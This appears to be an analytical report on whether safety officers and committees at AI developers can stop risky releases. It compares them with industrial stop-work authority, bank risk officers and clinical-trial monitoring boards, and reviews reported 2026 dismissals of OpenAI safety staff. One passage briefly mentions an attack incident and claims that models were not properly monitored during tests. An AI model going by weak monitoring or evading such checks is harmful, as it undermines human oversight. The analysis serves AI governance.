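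Access to the board matters because directors can't protect an officer in a dispute they don't know about, but using that access can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had shared a memo about weak security with board members. He said the company later told him it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to the dismissal.

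The board must also be able to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was not about stopping a particular model, but an officer who persuades the board may still gain little if the employees and investors side with the chief executive.

### Workers who may stop a job but don't

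Many industrial companies give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to halt any job they consider unsafe, whatever their rank and without asking permission. But according to *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a Society of Petroleum Engineers column, many front-line employees are too reluctant to stop a job in a real safety-critical situation, however often managers tell them they can.

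Fear partly explains why some workers don't use their power to stop work. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the workplace safety magazine Safety+Health, mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they did. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, reported in 2015 that some workers hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, and others because they feel intimidated or have colleagues who insist that they have always done the work this way. These accounts come from people who run safety programmes, so they are better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how much each one matters.

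People may also fail to stop work for reasons that have little to do with their superiors. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, points out that a worker may not recognise the hazard. When several people see it, each may leave it to someone else to act, as the passengers near Boston apparently did with the escalator. A safety officer who could not be dismissed might still make either mistake.

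Companies have mostly used assertiveness training and written policies to encourage workers to stop unsafe tasks. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites a study of ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The study found that stopping an unsafe task did not depend only on workers' willingness, and that training and policies do not necessarily address the most common influences on the decision.

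The same research found that people stop work in different ways. At an AI developer, an engineer who is nervous about an agent might cut its access to a server or postpone the riskiest test without declaring a stop. This can be a sensible way to reduce danger without confronting a manager. It also makes the use of stop powers hard to measure, because a count of formal stops leaves out the informal ones. There may also be no record of cases where nobody stops a dangerous job and nobody gets hurt.

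Industrial experience suggests that it would be risky for an AI developer to rely on the written rule. Hesitation may have contributed to the delay on 20 September, though the published accounts do not show that it did. Safety+Health recommends that employers investigate after every stop and thank the person who ordered it. A company would need to do this after false alarms too, since staff will notice how it treats an engineer whose unnecessary stop lost an afternoon of work.

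### Banks with powerful risk officers

A safety officer is more senior than most of these workers, and the closest equivalent in finance is a bank's chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including its members' banking experience and how often it met.

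Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Tail risk here is roughly the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Because the score came before the losses, heavy losses are less likely to have caused the weak risk management. But a third factor could have caused both. A board that dislikes risk may appoint a powerful risk officer and also keep the bank out of dangerous mortgages, and the bank might have been just as safe without the officer. A simple comparison could also make powerful officers look less useful than they are, if banks with dangerous businesses hire them because they need them.

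The study is therefore moderate evidence that an officer's standing matters, and weaker evidence about how to raise it. The index combines several features, so an AI company can't learn from it whether to start with the officer's pay or with the board committee. The index also doesn't measure whether the officer could block a trade, so an influential, well-paid adviser could have scored higher than a junior official with a veto.

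In the index, high pay is a sign of the officer's rank. At an AI company that is about to go public, if most of that pay comes as shares, it may also give the officer a reason not to delay a release.

### Medical boards that only recommend a stop

Some advisers have great influence without any power to stop. Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine the results while the trial is still running. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, then decides. (The boards that review research on human subjects, by contrast, can suspend a study themselves.)

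In one well-known example, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths. By the spring of 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking either of two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs, and the sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, stopped them. The institute was a public body with no drug to sell, so it had less to lose than a company would have.

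Sponsors seem to reject such advice rarely, but public records do not allow a reliable count. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, records whether a trial has a monitoring committee and may give a reason if the trial ends early, but it does not record what the committee recommended. A sponsor that quietly ignored a recommendation to stop would look the same in the register as one that never received any.

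Sponsors have fairly obvious reasons to listen to the committee. Its members normally work elsewhere, so they do not depend on the sponsor for their careers, even if it chose them and pays them a fee. While the trial is running, the sponsor's staff usually do not see how patients on each treatment are doing, so they have no rival analysis. If the sponsor ignored the committee and more patients died, it would have to explain itself to regulators and probably to a court.

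An AI company's chief executive is in a stronger position against their advisers. The executive can read the same test results as the safety staff and reach a different conclusion, and in most cases no regulator will ask why. The success of monitoring committees therefore supports an advisory role for people outside the company with their own access to the evidence much more than it supports one for a committee of employees.

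### The four tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares the two companies' main safety policies with the usual arrangement for a trial's monitoring committee. "No rule" again means only that the published policy doesn't contain one.

| | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SAG | A trial's monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No rule | Leadership chooses the members | The sponsor usually chooses people from outside its staff |
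| Removal | No rule | Leadership can decline to renew a one-year term | Usually the sponsor |
| Pay | No rule on salary or shares | No rule | A fee that does not depend on the trial's result |
| Access to the board | The RSO shares approved risk reports with the board, but has no stated right to take a refusal there | A board committee can require reports, but the group has no stated right to approach it | The committee advises the sponsor directly |

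Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal role in approval, but the published policy includes little to make the officer independent. It also doesn't require Anthropic to disclose how much of the officer's wealth is in company shares, which would help outsiders judge how free the officer is to refuse.

If Jared Kaplan still holds the post, being a co-founder may protect him better than any rule would, because a chief executive would find it hard to remove a co-founder quietly. But a co-founder probably also owns a lot of shares, and people can be as reluctant to refuse an old colleague as to refuse a boss. A less prominent successor would also start without this protection.

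The board might not learn that the RSO had refused to approve a risk report. The chief executive and the RSO must inform the board and the LTBT once they approve one, but the policy doesn't require this when either of them rejects it. The disagreement could come up in Anthropic's regular briefings to the LTBT on its plans, but an officer who is losing an argument needs a way to raise it the same day.

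Anthropic does more for employees who report a breach of its policy. They can report it anonymously, either to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect them from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, and must tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

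When a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy doesn't require this for reports about the chief executive. Such a report could go to the RSO and another executive who both owe their jobs to the chief executive, and the directors might not hear of it until the next quarterly update. Applying the same rule to both officers would easily close this gap.

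The promise against retaliation also protects people who report noncompliance, but an RSO who withholds a signature may not be reporting any. The officer may think everyone has followed the policy and the model is still dangerous. An engineer who halts a run because of a strange result may not be reporting noncompliance either. A company that wants people to use a stop power should promise not to punish them for using it in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

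OpenAI's rules make the SAG dependent on the company's leadership. A company can also weaken a safety role without dismissing anyone. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its work on catastrophic risks to other groups. OpenAI had reassigned the team's head in 2024, and the successor later left the team. Spreading safety work across the company may have advantages, but the staff who did that work no longer have a manager whose main job is to back them in a dispute.

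### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. None of them is known to have ordered a stop, so the case is only indirect evidence about stop powers, but their former colleagues may draw conclusions from it about what happens to people who cause trouble.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

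OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". OpenAI told Forlini's magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog's summary of press reports, says OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

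The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He responds that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. On 8 October, all three signed an open letter warning that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

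They addressed the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and another advisory council, according to Bot Mutiny. These are among the bodies supposed to advise or check OpenAI's leadership. By then, the three had lost their jobs.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman a letter about the case, with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

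According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they leave little evidence of whether a leak occurred.

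The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said the pause had ended four weeks before they wrote. If the 20 members of Congress did not know it had ended, they could hardly have checked who had agreed to lift it.

The law probably would not protect the three even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock, a specialist in AI law quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), explains that Californian law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have this protection, but withholds judgement on whether the dismissals were right. Nolan also cites a report that some of the information concerned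 the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reasons to keep secret.

An engineer who halts a training run may get even less protection from these laws, because stopping a run does not disclose anything. Unless the engineer had also reported a danger, any protection would have to come mainly from the company's rules or a contract.

Outsiders cannot yet tell which account of the dismissals is correct. If OpenAI's is, the company enforced an ordinary rule against people who happened to work on safety. But the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe, and OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons. An employee who doesn't know what was forbidden has a reason to avoid anything that might be, perhaps by letting a doubtful run continue. OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing secrets, for instance by having an independent person review the dismissals and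 tell staff whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

### Looking for a refusal

There appears to be no public case in which an AI safety officer or committee clearly stopped a training run or release that the chief executive wanted to continue. Several cases come close, but in each the work went ahead or the facts are disputed.

In one case, OpenAI's partner Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. A 2024 letter to Altman from the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan cites these reports. Microsoft at first denied this, but changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Requiring a board's approval offers little protection if people can start without it and the board doesn't find out.

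OpenAI released GPT-4o on schedule in May 2024, although employees were worried about how little time they had for safety tests. The company replied that it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch was stressful for its teams (Press Herald, 2024). Nothing suggests that any of the worried employees had the authority to hold the release.

The warnings before the Hugging Face attack are more troubling. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two employees who told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If the newspaper's account is right, the two employees had asked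 for roughly the kind of protection that might have limited the attack. The power to pause the tests until that protection was in place could have been very valuable, if they had dared to use it.

A safety executive was also reportedly fired after opposing a release. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, from February 2026, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the executive had opposed a plan to offer erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false". The report describes opposition to the plan, not a formal refusal to approve it.

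These cases make it plausible that safety staff often lack a stop power or fear the consequences of opposing a release. But the sample is biased, because reporters hear much more often about disputes that end in resignations and dismissals than about objections that persuade a chief executive to delay a release.

The lack of a public refusal fits both of the views set out at the start. Suppose two companies have each released 40 models, and each has a safety officer who must approve every release. At the first company, the officer had serious doubts about six of the models but signed anyway for fear of being fired. At the second, the chief executive knew the officer would refuse six of the models and had engineers fix them before asking for a signature. Neither officer has ever refused, so an outsider who counts refusals cannot tell which officer's power is useless and which is very effective.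 There may also have been refusals that companies never published.

Other records could distinguish the two companies. At the second, earlier drafts would show that release dates moved and engineers added safeguards after the officer commented. The French ethics committees left a similar record in the changes they asked for. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewer could count how often the RSO's objections changed a plan, although Anthropic describes the review as covering whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

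A company could also test its reviewers directly. If it already slips safety cases with known flaws into their work, it could pick half of those cases at random and let reviewers believe that the chief executive is eager for those projects to go ahead. If reviewers caught 50% of the flaws in that half and 80% in the other, the difference would be a fairly direct measure of how much they defer. The chief executive would have to agree to the experiment and to being told the result, and reviewers who suspected a test might be more willing to object than usual.
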